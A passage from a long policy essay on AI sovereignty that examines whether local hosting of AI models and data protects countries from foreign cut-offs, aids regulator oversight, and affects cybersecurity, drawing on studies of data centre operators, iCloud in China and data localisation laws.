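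A European operator that already had the weights on 12 June would not have had to do anything to keep the model running that night, because Lutnick's letter was addressed to Anthropic. But the operator's copy would still have been subject to American law. The order covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes, and Lutnick could have sent the operator a letter too. Washington would also have had a better legal argument than it had against Anthropic's chatbot. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, it is doubtful that access to a model is an export, but access to the weights is probably a release of technology.

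In that case the law would have been stronger but harder to enforce. The United States could have threatened the operator with fines, sanctions or the loss of its chip supply, and an operator with American customers might well have given in. But someone in Europe would have had to decide to comply, and a European government could have ordered the operator to carry on.

The protection therefore comes from a copy that works without the developer's permission and is held by people the foreign government can't easily punish. The building's location matters only because it puts those people under local law. If the software has to check a licence with a server in California every morning, or the developer keeps the keys that unlock the weights, the European operator can be cut off just as the American company's customers could. Of the EU's four proposed assurance levels, only the highest tests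 for foreign control of the software.

Local ownership of a data center isn't enough to stop a foreign government from reading data or cutting off a model if a foreign company operates it. In the United Arab Emirates, the state-aligned company G42 owns the infrastructure in its partnership with Microsoft, but Microsoft keeps operational control, according to *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). A US government order to Microsoft would therefore work much the same way there as in the United States. The outcome is less clear for Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, because only EU residents operate it. The US government would have to act through the parent company, and nobody knows whether the European staff would refuse to comply.

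A developer that can't cut off the hospital's model also can't recall it if it proves dangerous. If Mythos 5 had been running in Europe under someone else's control, Anthropic could not have recalled it even if the government's fears had been right.

### Who runs the world's data centres

The review of 775 projects outside the United States suggests that most countries that build data centres have not reached the third arrangement. Richardson and colleagues searched for projects in 193 countries during 2024. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, a standard question about each country's "sovereign compute projects", then followed the results to news articles, government announcements and industry reports, and checked every entry by hand. They found projects in 123 countries, with about $360 billion of existing and planned investment. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the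 data centre or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, including in China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

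American companies run about three quarters of the AI investment whose operator is known. That may overstate their overall share, since a small local operator is probably harder to identify from press reports than Microsoft is. But even if every unidentified operator were domestic, American companies would still run more than half of the total.

The suppliers are even more concentrated. Every AI project with published information about its graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, used American designs. American companies were involved in 93% of AI investment as operators, owners, funders or suppliers. A domestic operator can therefore be free of American orders about its daily operations and still need American permission for its next shipment of chips.

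Richardson and colleagues estimate that the United States could claim jurisdiction over about 76% of the world's computing capacity. They take the 54% they place on American soil and add 48% of the remainder to account for data centres that American companies run abroad. The calculation is shaky because the 54% comes from a count of hyperscale (very large) data centres, while the 48% is a share of investment in projects of all sizes, and a dollar doesn't buy the same amount of computing everywhere. The safer conclusion is that a government planning to build data centres at home to escape American orders should first ask who will run them.

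### What a country still has to import

Even if a domestic company runs the model in a domestic data centre and holds a working copy of the weights, the country can still depend on foreign suppliers. Tanner and colleagues, at the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, find full independence infeasible "for almost any country". They divide AI into layers, including minerals, electricity, chips, networks, data, models and trained staff, and look for where a few countries or companies dominate. Advanced chips involve American designs, Taiwanese factories, South Korean memory, and Dutch and Japanese manufacturing equipment. China refines many of the minerals. The United States and China lead in most layers, but each depends on suppliers in the other and in third countries.

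Brookings' donors include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, all of which would lose business if governments insisted on domestic technology. The finding about chip supply doesn't depend on trusting the donors, because it rests on well-known facts about who makes what. A reader might be more cautious about the proposed remedy, because it would leave the donors with plenty of customers. The researchers call it "managed interdependence", which means spreading purchases among several suppliers and allies, and using common standards so that a customer can switch between them.

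For the operator in country A, these dependencies would show up gradually after a cut-off. The model would work as before at first. But when someone found a flaw in the software that manages the chips, the American vendor would not be allowed to send the fix. Licences for other programs would come up for renewal. As chips failed, the operator would have to replace them from its own stock or shut down part of the service. The hospital also couldn't get the developer's later models, which would have newer medical knowledge and stronger safeguards. Tanner and colleagues suggest stockpiles, open technical standards and contracts with several clouds as partial remedies, though they concede that contractual safeguards have limits in a geopolitical crisis.

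### Time and bargaining power

Defenders of hosting rules can accept all this and reply that they only wanted partial independence. A country that can manage alone for six months is harder to bully than one that can manage for an hour. It has time to find another supplier, and the government threatening it knows that results won't be instant.

Customers lost access to Fable 5 for less than three weeks, so a hospital with any adequate fallback would have got through without much trouble. The fallback didn't have to be domestic in this case, because Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models were still running, and most customers could switch to one of them. Security teams that had used Mythos 5 were worse off, because by Anthropic's account no other model was as good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*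 (2026) describes allies whose cyber capabilities suffered from the loss. A local fallback, such as an open-weight model the hospital had already downloaded and tested, would matter far more if the US government restricted every American model at once, which it has never done.

Less evidence supports the claim about bargaining power. Britain is a close ally, and its AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards, yet its efforts failed, which shows that good relations with the home state are a poor substitute for leverage. The suspension ended after Anthropic made promises to the American government, and trusted American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that European protests ended the suspension sooner. This doesn't refute the theory, because the protesting governments had no substitute for Mythos 5 and didn't threaten to withhold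 anything.

Leverage comes from having something the other side needs. Europe's best example is ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for the machines that print the most advanced chips. An American-owned data centre in Frankfurt also gives Germany some leverage, since the owner wouldn't want to lose it, but shutting it would also hurt German customers.

Building at home is also slow and uncertain. Richardson and colleagues found reports of serious setbacks, such as delays and cancellations, in 12% of all projects and 25% of those in France and the Netherlands. A government with a limited budget would probably get more protection from a modest fallback system that its own people can run, with stored spare chips and a yearly drill, than from requiring an American company to put its servers within the country.

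## Does local hosting give regulators better oversight?

Hosting rules are also supposed to put AI within reach of a country's own authorities. Suppose the hospital's model starts leaving blood thinners out of discharge instructions, and the health regulator in country A wants to know how often it happened, why, and how to stop it. If the model runs in a data centre near A's capital, the regulator can send people there. They could stop the model quite easily but would find it harder to learn why it went wrong.

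### What officials can do at a local data centre

If a country's laws allow it, officials can inspect a local site, seize machines, order the operator to keep logs, question its staff and shut the site down without asking another government for help. These powers depend on the country's own laws, and hosting a server there doesn't add to them.

Inspection needs the least technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who count a data centre's chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. The paper is about treaties between states, but a national inspector could do the same. An inspector could also cut the site's foreign connections for ten minutes and see whether a hospital that uses the model still gets answers. If it does, the site can run the model on its own, though the provider might normally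 send requests elsewhere. A failure wouldn't prove that the model runs abroad, because the site might just rely on a foreign login system.

Regulators can only inspect logs that have been kept. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and some customers can arrange for it to keep none. A regulator who hears about the blood thinners after three months may find that the logs have been deleted, so the law has to require longer storage in advance. Some of the evidence is in A regardless of where the model is hosted, because the hospital keeps its own discharge letters. The provider's logs could add which version of the model wrote the letters and whether other hospitals had the same problem.

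Seizing the machines preserves evidence that someone might otherwise delete, but it also cuts off the hospital's service. Encrypted disks are useless without the keys, which the local staff may not have. They mostly replace broken hardware and watch the cooling, and the engineers who understand the model are probably in B.

Local hosting helps a regulator most when it wants to shut a model down, because cutting the electricity works whether or not the company cooperates. But this stops only the copies in that building, and the company could serve the country from abroad unless the country also blocked the connection. Local hosting matters little when the user is a hospital, since the regulator can forbid the hospital to use the model wherever it runs. Shutting down the model itself is more useful for a public chatbot with millions of users, but the regulator then has to deal with the foreign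 copies as well.

### What the regulator still wouldn't know

Nobody can tell from the weights which medical texts the developer used in training or what it found in its own tests. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what a cloud provider can learn about its customers' work. The provider can probably tell training from inference and estimate how much computing each job used. Without access to the customer's code and data, it can't check what went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. A regulator would learn even less from A's data centre, because the developer trained the hospital's model in B.

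Confidential computing might eventually let a developer prove that it ran a test without revealing anything else, but in 2024 Heim and colleagues found that nobody had fully validated such techniques in practice. For now, the regulator needs the developer's own records.

Oversight also needs people who can evaluate a model, and a hosting rule doesn't supply them. Evaluators can do much of their work over a network. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5, although no British rule required the model to run in Britain. Local hosting could still help regulators confirm that the model tested is the one in use, a problem that Scher and Thiergart raise. An inspector with access to the server could check that its weights file matched the one the evaluators had examined.

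If the evaluators find the fault, the technicians in A can switch the model off or go back to an older version, but the developer in B would have to do any retraining. A's regulator can fine the developer's local subsidiary or ban the product, but it could do both even if the servers were in B.

Ansari argues that much of the world has effective leverage only over inference, because few countries have the computing power to train large models and so most have no training runs to regulate. That is a good reason for A to supervise how its hospitals use AI, but it is less clear whether the chips need to be in the country for it to do so.

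### Can anyone prove where a request went?

Oversight through location works only if the hospital's requests stay in A. Ansari describes jurisdiction-bounded inference, which combines three measures to keep them there. A region restriction sets which data centres the provider's software may use to handle a request. A network perimeter blocks connections between the service and machines outside an approved group. The provider also keeps the audit logs in A, where a local court can order their release.

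| Measure | What a customer or regulator can check | What rests on the provider's word |
|---|---|---|
| Region restriction | The setting, and a record of the region that accepted and routed each request | Which chips ran the model |
| Network perimeter | Whether a forbidden connection fails when someone tries it | Whether the provider's own systems have another way through |
| Logs kept in the territory | Whether the records exist and a local court can get them | Whether they are complete and true |

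A log entry that names A's region, as in the first row, records where the request entered the system and where the software sent it, but not where the chips that produced the answer are. If the local site ran short of capacity and the provider passed the work to another country without disclosing it, the log could look the same.

Google also offers some services based on its Gemini 3 models only from a "global" location, so no setting will keep those services in A. For other companies' models on its cloud, Google can record requests and responses in a table the customer owns, but only if the customer has chosen a regional connection. The hospital could then show the regulator its own record, although the table would still be on Google's machines.

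Ansari considers these measures only partly effective even against a moderately capable provider, and a state could run the model on machines outside the platform, where none of the settings apply. For a hospital buying from a large commercial cloud, carelessness is the more likely problem, and the measures are useful there because a wrong setting shows up in the logs. A provider that has promised local inference in a contract also risks a lawsuit if an employee reveals that it broke that promise.

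### Cloud companies as intermediaries

A regulator could get a lot of information without visiting a data centre by requiring cloud companies to collect it. Heim and colleagues propose that these companies act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks already have to check for money laundering and airlines have to verify who is on board. The companies would help protect models from theft, keep records of who uses large amounts of computing power, check what developers report to the government, and cut off customers who break the rules.

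Cloud providers' billing systems already contain much of the data needed for oversight. Training one of the largest models takes tens of thousands of top-end chips for months, so few customers can do it, and the provider knows who is paying. A developer might divide a training run among several clouds to stay below a reporting threshold, so providers would have to monitor each customer's computing speed as well as its total computation, and perhaps share some information with each other.

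None of this depends on where the chips are. Heim and colleagues explicitly aim their proposal at the legal entities that own and operate data centres rather than at the sites. An earlier proposal, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), defines a provider by whether it gives access to computing power, including to customers abroad. It also allows for including technology companies that use their own chips internally.

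The United States began taking this approach in 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which a later administration revoked. Under the order, American cloud companies were to report foreign customers who trained very large models, and the draft rules would also have required their foreign resellers to identify customers. Washington could demand this because the cloud companies were American. Country A has no such companies, but it can regulate the subsidiary that signs the hospital's contract.

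Italy shows what a regulator can do without a hosting rule. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI, which then had only a designated representative in the EU, blocked Italian users and returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, an objection form and an age check. In January 2025 the authority questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the open weights.

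OpenAI negotiated because it wanted the Italian market and expected to do business in Europe for years. DeepSeek apparently felt it had less to lose. Under a hosting rule, the country could have inspected DeepSeek's servers only if DeepSeek had agreed to put them in Italy, and a company that denied being subject to European law probably wouldn't have built a data centre to comply with an Italian law. Even India's central bank enforced its payment-data rule by restricting access to the market, barring Mastercard from taking new customers.

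The EU's AI Act requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. The Commission can demand documents from developers, evaluate their models and fine them, wherever the models run.

Local machines become more useful to regulators where a company's legal presence isn't enough. Heim and colleagues want governments to make spot checks on cloud companies, especially where the cloud company and the developer are the same firm or close partners, as with Google's own models or Amazon's investment in Anthropic. Both sides then gain from rapid progress and have a reason to cover for each other. Country A's inspectors can turn up unannounced at a site in A, but they would need country B's permission to visit one in B. A's laws may also conflict with B's, so that a subsidiary in A can't hand over what A demands without its parent breaking the law in B. Heim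 and colleagues suggest that allied governments resolve such conflicts by agreeing that the cloud company will report to the government of the customer's country.

### Many national copies and joint inspections

Governments might also want to check on each other, not only on companies, for instance to confirm that nobody is using a dangerous model in ways they had all agreed to forbid. No such agreement exists yet, but Scher and Thiergart worked out how countries such as the United States and China might verify one. Every copy of the model matters here, because a government that wanted to cheat would use one that nobody was monitoring.

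They see promise in securing the weights so well that they can't leave a particular data centre, and then monitoring that data centre closely. Physical access could replace a lot of technology that isn't ready, including chips that report their own location. They also point out that concentrating AI chips in fewer countries would mean fewer governments whose cooperation is essential.

Hosting rules make it harder to oversee a model's use worldwide. Suppose a developer runs its best model at three sites in two countries, and then 30 governments require inference within their own borders. Inspectors would need access to at least 30 more sites and the agreement of 30 governments. If one government refused, or let inspectors see only half of a building, the others could no longer be sure they had accounted for all use of the model. Regulators might together know less about the model's use worldwide,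 even if each knew more about its use in its own country.

Governments without a site of their own can reasonably object that if the model runs only in the United States and China, they have to rely on two powerful states to watch each other honestly. Country A could instead ask for its own inspectors to have a place at the few sites, as members of the International Atomic Energy Agency rely on a shared inspectorate for nuclear plants. It would then learn something about all use of the model without holding a copy. Getting the host states to agree would be the hard part, and Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will from the start. The scheme also wouldn't cover open-weight models, which anyone can run in private.

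### When the host state is the threat

Better access for the authorities helps a hospital's patients if the authorities want to prevent bad prescriptions, but it is bad for a dissident whose messages are on the same kind of server. Apple's storage of Chinese users' iCloud data is a well-documented example of the second situation, although it concerns photos, messages and backups rather than AI.

Until early 2018, Apple kept the keys to Chinese users' accounts in the United States, so Chinese authorities had to go through the American legal system to get an account's contents (The Daily Star, *Apple moves to store iCloud keys in China, raising human rights fears*). They seem to have got very little, since Apple reportedly refused every Chinese request from 2013 to mid-2017, covering 176 users (Wccftech, *Apple’s iCloud Data Storage in China Includes Cryptographic Keys*).

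China's Cybersecurity Law then took effect. Apple argued unsuccessfully that it shouldn't apply to iCloud, according to a company statement quoted by MacRumors (2018). On 28 February 2018, Apple handed operation of iCloud in mainland China to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data (GCBD), a state-owned company, according to Caixin Global's *Apple Hands Off China iCloud Data Operations* (2018). Apple also moved the service's encryption keys to China.

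*A Hard Bargain for Apple in China* (Nicas, Zhong and Wakabayashi, 2021), a New York Times investigation of the arrangement, drew on internal Apple documents, court filings and interviews with 17 current and former employees. It found that Chinese state employees physically managed the computers, and that Apple had given up the encryption technology it used elsewhere because China wouldn't allow it. Chinese authorities now request data from GCBD instead of Apple. American law had long prohibited American companies from giving data to Chinese law enforcement, and Apple believed the new arrangement shielded it from that law.

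Apple's *iCloud operated by GCBD Terms and Conditions* name GCBD as the iCloud provider in mainland China. Users agree that GCBD may have access to what they store and may disclose it under applicable law.

Apple said it had "never compromised the security" of users or their data in China or elsewhere (Hackett, 2021, *Apple's unholy compromises in China*). It also claims to control the encryption keys. Critics cited by DW say this doesn't matter, because the authorities need only a Chinese legal order to get access. Amnesty International says GCBD must comply with criminal investigators and has few legal ways, if any, to refuse. Apple's claim and the critics' can both be true, since a company that controls the keys can still be ordered to use them.

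The amount of data the authorities have taken is harder to establish. Apple reported providing iCloud content in nine cases in the three years after the law took effect, and in none in the three years before. Nine is a small number for a country of China's size, but Apple didn't say how many accounts each case covered. Apple didn't fully trust the new sites and cut them off from its other networks because the Chinese government in effect owned them, 9to5Mac (2021) reports. An AI developer might have the same worry about its weights.

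Apple's defenders argue that the alternative was worse. John Gruber, a writer on Apple, thought that China would otherwise have shut iCloud down and probably banned Apple's devices, and that iCloud might still be among the most private services available to ordinary people there. iCloud's terms in China now also offer Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting under which only the user's devices hold the keys to most of the data. If it works in China as Apple describes it elsewhere, a state employee in the data centre would see mostly scrambled files.

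Apple stopped offering the same setting to new users in Britain after the government reportedly ordered it in secret to provide access to encrypted data. Britain had no rule requiring Apple to store the data in the country, so a government can evidently weaken users' protection through a company's legal presence alone. But China gained more from local hosting than Italy or Britain could have gained by writing to a subsidiary, because the move put the keys and the operator under Chinese law and Chinese authorities no longer needed an American court.

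Encryption would protect chatbot users less, because ordinary chips need the question in readable form. If the model runs in a state-run data centre, the state may be able to read the question too.

### Models that answer to the state

Human rights groups also object to the risk of censorship. Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*, by co-authors of Freedom House's annual report on internet freedom, argues that governments can build it into the models they supervise. China and Vietnam already require chatbots from both foreign and domestic developers to follow the Communist Party line on sensitive subjects. In a November 2025 experiment by the research lab Gazzetta, DeepSeek's chatbot had more information about Chinese labour organising than ChatGPT or Gemini did, but suppressed it more aggressively.

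This is good evidence that state supervision can distort a model, but it provides little evidence about the effect of local hosting. China enforces its rules mainly by deciding which services may operate, and its censorship rules would apply to a chatbot hosted in Singapore if the company wanted Chinese customers.

Local hosting matters more when a government wants to cut its people off from the outside world. Belarus blocked all websites hosted abroad before its presidential election in January 2025. Such a blackout does much less damage if banks and hospitals have a domestic AI model than if they depend on a foreign one. A senior scientist on Iran's national AI platform said its designers meant it to work even if the country were completely disconnected from the global internet. The same feature would keep an Iranian hospital running under foreign sanctions, and also make it easier for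 the government to disconnect everyone else during a protest.

The Just Security article acknowledges that states have good reasons to control how AI handles sensitive government data. It describes the risk from government access as greatest where courts, journalists and civil society can't hold the government to account, although democracies also use their access. In 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence law to obtain access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts, according to Heim and colleagues. The Just Security article recommends human rights impact assessments and collecting only the data that a service needs.

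The second recommendation is awkward for a regulator that wants long, detailed logs. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to intercepting communications than to checking a company's accounts. In A, the records that help the health regulator trace the missing blood thinners would also reveal which patients had asked about an abortion or an HIV test. A law requiring the provider to keep these records therefore has to specify who may open them, for what purpose and with whose permission.

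## Did data localisation laws protect data from attackers?

Supporters of hosting rules often argue that keeping data in the country protects it from hackers as well as from foreign governments. There is hardly any evidence about this for AI models, but data localisation laws have a longer record. *The Risks to Cybersecurity from Data Localization* (Swire and Kennedy-Mayo, 2025) cites a count of 144 restrictions in at least 62 countries by 2021, roughly double the number in 2017.

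Swire and Kennedy-Mayo of the Georgia Institute of Technology think these laws mostly hinder the people defending the data. They look at "hard" localisation, which forbids sending a category of data abroad. A softer rule might require a local copy but also allow transfers. Hard localisation can be explicit, as in China's outright bans on some transfers, or it can result from legal risk. A 2020 EU court ruling and the guidance that followed made it legally risky to send readable personal data to the United States. In 2021 Portugal's data protection authority ordered a government agency to stop using the American security company Cloudflare. A 2023 agreement eased transfers between the EU and the United States, though opponents soon challenged it in court.

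### Thirteen headings out of fourteen

To see how a ban on moving personal data out of the country would affect security, Swire and Kennedy-Mayo went through the 2013 edition of ISO 27002, an international standard that lists measures for protecting an organisation's information. That edition groups the measures under 14 headings, such as access control, cryptography and relations with suppliers. For each heading, they asked what the ban would make harder.

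Swire and Kennedy-Mayo used the EU's definition of personal data, which is broad enough to include usernames, device identifiers and internet addresses. Security logs contain many of these details, so a law meant to protect patients' privacy can also prevent a security team abroad from seeing who logged in. They concluded that security would suffer under 13 of the 14 headings. The exception was physical security, because guards and locks are already local.

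The number 13 is a count of the parts of security work a ban would affect, not a measure of how much damage it would do. Under staff management, one of Swire and Kennedy-Mayo's examples is that a manager abroad couldn't see which local employees had finished their security training. That is a nuisance, yet it counts as much as losing the ability to trace an intruder. They also point out that finding a harm doesn't rule out a benefit. Extra backups, for example, make data harder to lose but easier to steal.

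### What defenders would lose

The most basic problem is that a company can no longer manage its security as a whole. Suppose a thief uses one employee's stolen password to log in to systems in Munich and Mumbai at the same time. Each login looks normal by itself, and only someone who sees both would notice anything wrong. If the EU alone bans data transfers abroad, the company can move its security team to Europe and send all its logs there. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo call this the "black hole effect", because data can go in but can't come out. If India bans transfers as well, no team is allowed to see both logins.

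A ban can also cut organisations off from outside security companies. Most hospitals don't employ anyone who can work out how an intruder got into their network, so they hire a specialist firm. The firm's best investigator may live abroad, and under a strict ban she couldn't examine the hospital's logs remotely. She could fly in, but she couldn't take the evidence home on her laptop. In a small country, the firm might not offer the service.

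Some supporters of localisation hope that domestic security companies will fill the gap. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo expect attackers to take advantage while the local industry is still learning, though they accept that China may be an exception because it has a large market and depends little on foreign vendors.

Organisations also warn each other about attacks for free. If a bank in Spain notices a fraudster using certain accounts and internet addresses, it can pass them to a bank in Brazil, but a hard ban could make that warning illegal. The Cross-Border Data Forum, where Swire is research director, argued in 2026 that such sharing had become more urgent because AI models like Anthropic's Mythos were finding so many software flaws. This argument is only partly convincing. A law about personal data could block evidence about who was exploiting a flaw, but it wouldn't stop anyone from sending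 a description of the flaw abroad, because the description contains no personal data.

Legislators could avoid much of this harm by writing exceptions. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo suggest letting local staff refer problems they can't solve to foreign experts. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would allow this only at its lowest level.

### Half the sensors, twice the wait

A companion paper by Swire, Kennedy-Mayo and colleagues (2024), *Risks to cybersecurity from data localization, organized by techniques, tactics and procedures*, uses ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour kept by the American non-profit MITRE. ATT&CK sorts this behaviour by 14 goals, such as getting into a system, gaining wider access and taking data out. In a 2023 draft, Swire and colleagues judged that losing access to personal data would make it harder to defend against 13 of the 14.

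Threat hunters assume that an intruder is already inside a system and look for traces, often account names and internet addresses. Investigators who follow a stolen account from machine to machine may lose the trail when it crosses a border. Companies also hire testers to break into their own systems, and these testers would have to stop at borders that a real attacker would cross.

The paper also tries to put a number on the damage. In its model, an attacker probes a list of 100 million internet addresses for a flaw nobody knows about, at one address a minute to avoid attention. A security company protects 100,000 of those addresses, or one in a thousand, and spots the attack as soon as the attacker touches one of them. The chance that this has happened after *n* probes is roughly

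1 − (1 − 1/1,000)ⁿ

and reaches 80% after about 1,600 probes, or 27 hours. Now suppose localisation laws split the company's system into two halves that can't share data. Each half protects one address in 2,000, and Swire and colleagues calculate that it needs 55 hours to reach 80%. They describe this as more than double the time, but their formula gives just under 54 hours, which is almost exactly double.

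That result follows from the assumptions, since an attacker takes twice as long to hit a sensor when there are half as many. But the attacker is still probing both halves, so the chance that at least one of them detects the attack within 27 hours is still 80%. The other half is worse off only if nobody can warn it, and a warning that described the flaw without including personal data would recover most of the lost time. Swire and colleagues also note that a ban on sending data out wouldn't necessarily stop data from coming in. The country with the law might therefore still see all the attack data while its neighbours lost access to some of it, at least until the neighbours stopped sharing in return.

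Companies with a stake in the question have supported much of this research. Three of the companion paper's six authors work for CrowdStrike, which sells security services that pool data from many customers, and Microsoft helped to fund both papers. Students at Columbia SIPA (2023) wrote a report on the subject for Palo Alto Networks, another security company. These companies know how defenders work, but they would also lose business under hard localisation.

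### What happened to breaches

Swire and his co-authors reason about how localisation would affect security, but they don't count breaches before and after a law took effect. William Akoto, Samantha Bradshaw and Trey Herr tried to measure the effect by compiling a global dataset of localisation laws and policies and statistically comparing countries with and without them. They found no discernible effect on the likelihood of breaches, and countries with such laws were just as vulnerable to data theft and disruptive attacks as the others, according to American University's *Do data localization policies really improve cybersecurity outcomes?* (2026).

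This result counts against governments' claims that localisation protects data from hackers. It also doesn't fit very well with predictions that the laws would do serious harm, because countries with them should then have done worse. But the university's summary gives neither the size of the estimated effect nor its margin of error, so the laws could still have helped or hurt modestly.

Comparing whole countries can also hide the effects of these laws. India's payment rule covers payment companies, so any change in their security would be hard to see among all the attacks on India. Countries that suffer many attacks may also be more likely to pass such laws, which would make the laws look less effective than they are. The number of laws is uncertain too. *The Impact of the Russia-Ukraine Conflict on the Cloud Computing Risk Landscape* (2025) gives nearly 100 measures in about 40 countries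 by early 2023, fewer than the count for 2021 that Swire and Kennedy-Mayo cite. A study that counted soft and hard rules together might miss an effect that only the hard ones have.

Researchers have found effects for other kinds of law. *Banking system stability* (2025) compared records across countries and found fewer cyber incidents, and smaller losses, after governments enacted laws against cybercrime. *The Effects of Privacy Regulation on the Supply of Stolen Data* (Frailey, 2024) compared changes over time between data affected by the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law, and data that wasn't. It estimated that the law had cut the supply of stolen data on illicit markets by 60%. Research summarised by the University of East Anglia compared firms newly exposed to the GDPR with firms in health care, banking and insurance, which already faced stricter rules. It found a fall equivalent to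 about 10 breaches a year.

Swire and Kennedy-Mayo treat the GDPR's limits on data transfers as localisation in practice, yet these studies associate the GDPR with fewer breaches and less stolen data. The GDPR also requires companies to protect data with up-to-date security measures and to report most breaches within 72 hours. Those duties are more likely than the transfer limits to explain the improvement, especially as the limits became much stricter only after the 2020 ruling. A government that wants fewer breaches would probably do better to copy the security duties than the transfer limits.

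### The case for keeping data at home

A hospital may also want to keep its records from foreign governments. A foreign court has a harder time demanding them if they are stored in the country and controlled by a domestic company. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo acknowledge this possible benefit but leave government surveillance out of their analysis, so none of their 13 headings covers it. A ministry that fears a foreign intelligence service more than a criminal gang might reasonably accept some loss of ordinary security in return. But a local server gives little protection if an American company still controls the data, as the Dublin emails showed.

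Supporters also argue that localisation leaves attackers abroad with fewer ways in. A patient's record that never leaves country A can't leak from a backup in country B or through a careless administrator in a third country. That is true for a single record, because fewer places hold a copy. But the company may give attackers more ways in overall, since it has to run and protect a separate data centre in each country with such a law. *The Impact of the Russia-Ukraine Conflict on the Cloud Computing Risk Landscape* warns about this and adds that localisation can raise the cost of managing data by up to 55%. Most hackers also work over a network, and a server connected to the internet in country A is as easy to reach from abroad as one in country B.

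Splitting a company's systems by country could still limit the damage from a break-in. If the Munich and Mumbai offices have separate accounts and no connection, a thief who gets into one can't simply move on to the other. ISO 27002 recommends dividing networks into separate zones, though Swire and Kennedy-Mayo note that it suggests dividing them by level of trust or by department, not by country. The benefit depends largely on whether the company really separates the systems. If the machines stay connected and the company only stops its security team from looking across the border, the law hinders that team without stopping an attacker from moving between offices.

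Local hosting might also make it clearer who is responsible after an attack. Italy drafted a decree that would have required the infrastructure and staff for certain security services to be in the country. Its cybersecurity agency wanted to inspect sites in person and find out what caused an incident. Italy later dropped the strict version, so its experience doesn't show whether the requirement would have worked. The reasoning is sensible for a hospital with a single local supplier, but less so for one whose supplier buys software from a dozen countries.

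*The Global Fight Over Who Controls Your Data Just Escalated* (Freestone, 2026) reports a survey of 286 security and compliance professionals in Canada, Europe and the Middle East. It was published by Kiteworks, which sells data protection and compliance products. In the previous year, 23% of the Canadian organisations had suffered a "data sovereignty-related incident", compared with 32% in Europe and 44% in the Middle East. Among all respondents, 63% linked complying with sovereignty rules to better security. Freestone, who is Kiteworks' chief strategy officer, concludes that incidents are most common where sovereignty controls are weakest.

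The survey can't show that the controls prevented anything. The three regions differ in many ways besides their sovereignty rules, and an organisation that is good at compliance may simply be well run. The survey also defines incidents very broadly, including regulatory investigations and unauthorised transfers abroad, and only 17% of respondents reported a data breach with sovereignty implications. Canada is also an odd example of the benefits of local hosting, because its main federal privacy law for companies, PIPEDA, generally lets them send personal data abroad as long as they remain responsible for protecting it. Canada's low rate is, if anything, evidence that good compliance helps even without a general hosting rule.

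### From patient records to model weights

A hosting rule would affect weights differently from personal data, because weights are one large, valuable file instead of many small records.

| | Personal data | Closed model weights |
|---|---|---|
| What there is to protect | Many records, which change all the time | One large file, or a set of files, that stays the same until the next version |
| Effect of a hosting rule | Keeps each country's records apart | Puts a complete copy in each country |
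| What a thief gets from one site | That country's records | The whole model |
| What part of the data is worth | A single record can be enough for fraud | Usually little, unless the thief gets most of the file |

The problem of divided security management doesn't automatically carry over to model weights. A rule that country A must have a copy of the weights doesn't stop a developer in country B from monitoring the machines in A or reading their logs. The problem returns if the rule also covers logs and staff, as the EU proposal would from level 2 upwards. An American developer could put a full security team in Europe, which is affordable for a market of that size. If several smaller countries made the same demands, the developer would have to rely on separate teams that couldn't see each other's logs. A missed intrusion would also do more harm than it does with patient records, because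 a thief needs only one copy of the weights.

The effect of losing outside security services depends on who runs the model. A leading developer can send its own specialists to a new site or use a large cloud company that already has some there. A domestic operator in a small country is much more likely to need foreign help. If the law excludes foreign security companies, that operator could have to protect one of the world's most valuable files with only the expertise it can hire locally. The stricter European levels could create this problem, since level 3 bars subcontractors under foreign control as well as foreign cloud companies. Large European security firms could fill some of the gap, but a country of five million people would struggle to do so alone.

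Localisation rules affect the sharing of threat information least. A rule that covers only weights leaves a site in A free to warn every other site about an attack, because weights contain no record of who has tried to break in. Developers would have good reason to share these warnings, since the same thief may try another copy of the model next. The only obstacle would be a separate privacy law that stops the site from sending account names or internet addresses abroad, and a narrow security exception would largely solve that.

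The doubling in Swire and colleagues' model doesn't apply to weights either, because it describes an attacker who probes millions of addresses, whereas someone who wants a particular AI model will choose one of the few sites that hold it. Akoto, Bradshaw and Herr's finding is also less reassuring for weights than for personal data, because it comes from breaches across whole economies, and most organisations own nothing that a foreign state would spend years trying to steal.

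Swire and Kennedy-Mayo found that data localisation affected every heading of security except physical security, but physical security becomes a concern when the rules cover model weights. If thirty sites run the same closed model, a bribed guard at any of them could expose the whole model, whereas a bribed guard at one of thirty national stores of patient records would expose only that country's patients.

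## What happens to locally hosted systems in war or disaster?

Physical security also means surviving fires and missiles, and guards and locks offer little protection against either. In March 2026, a war in the Gulf tested whether locally hosted systems could survive them.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

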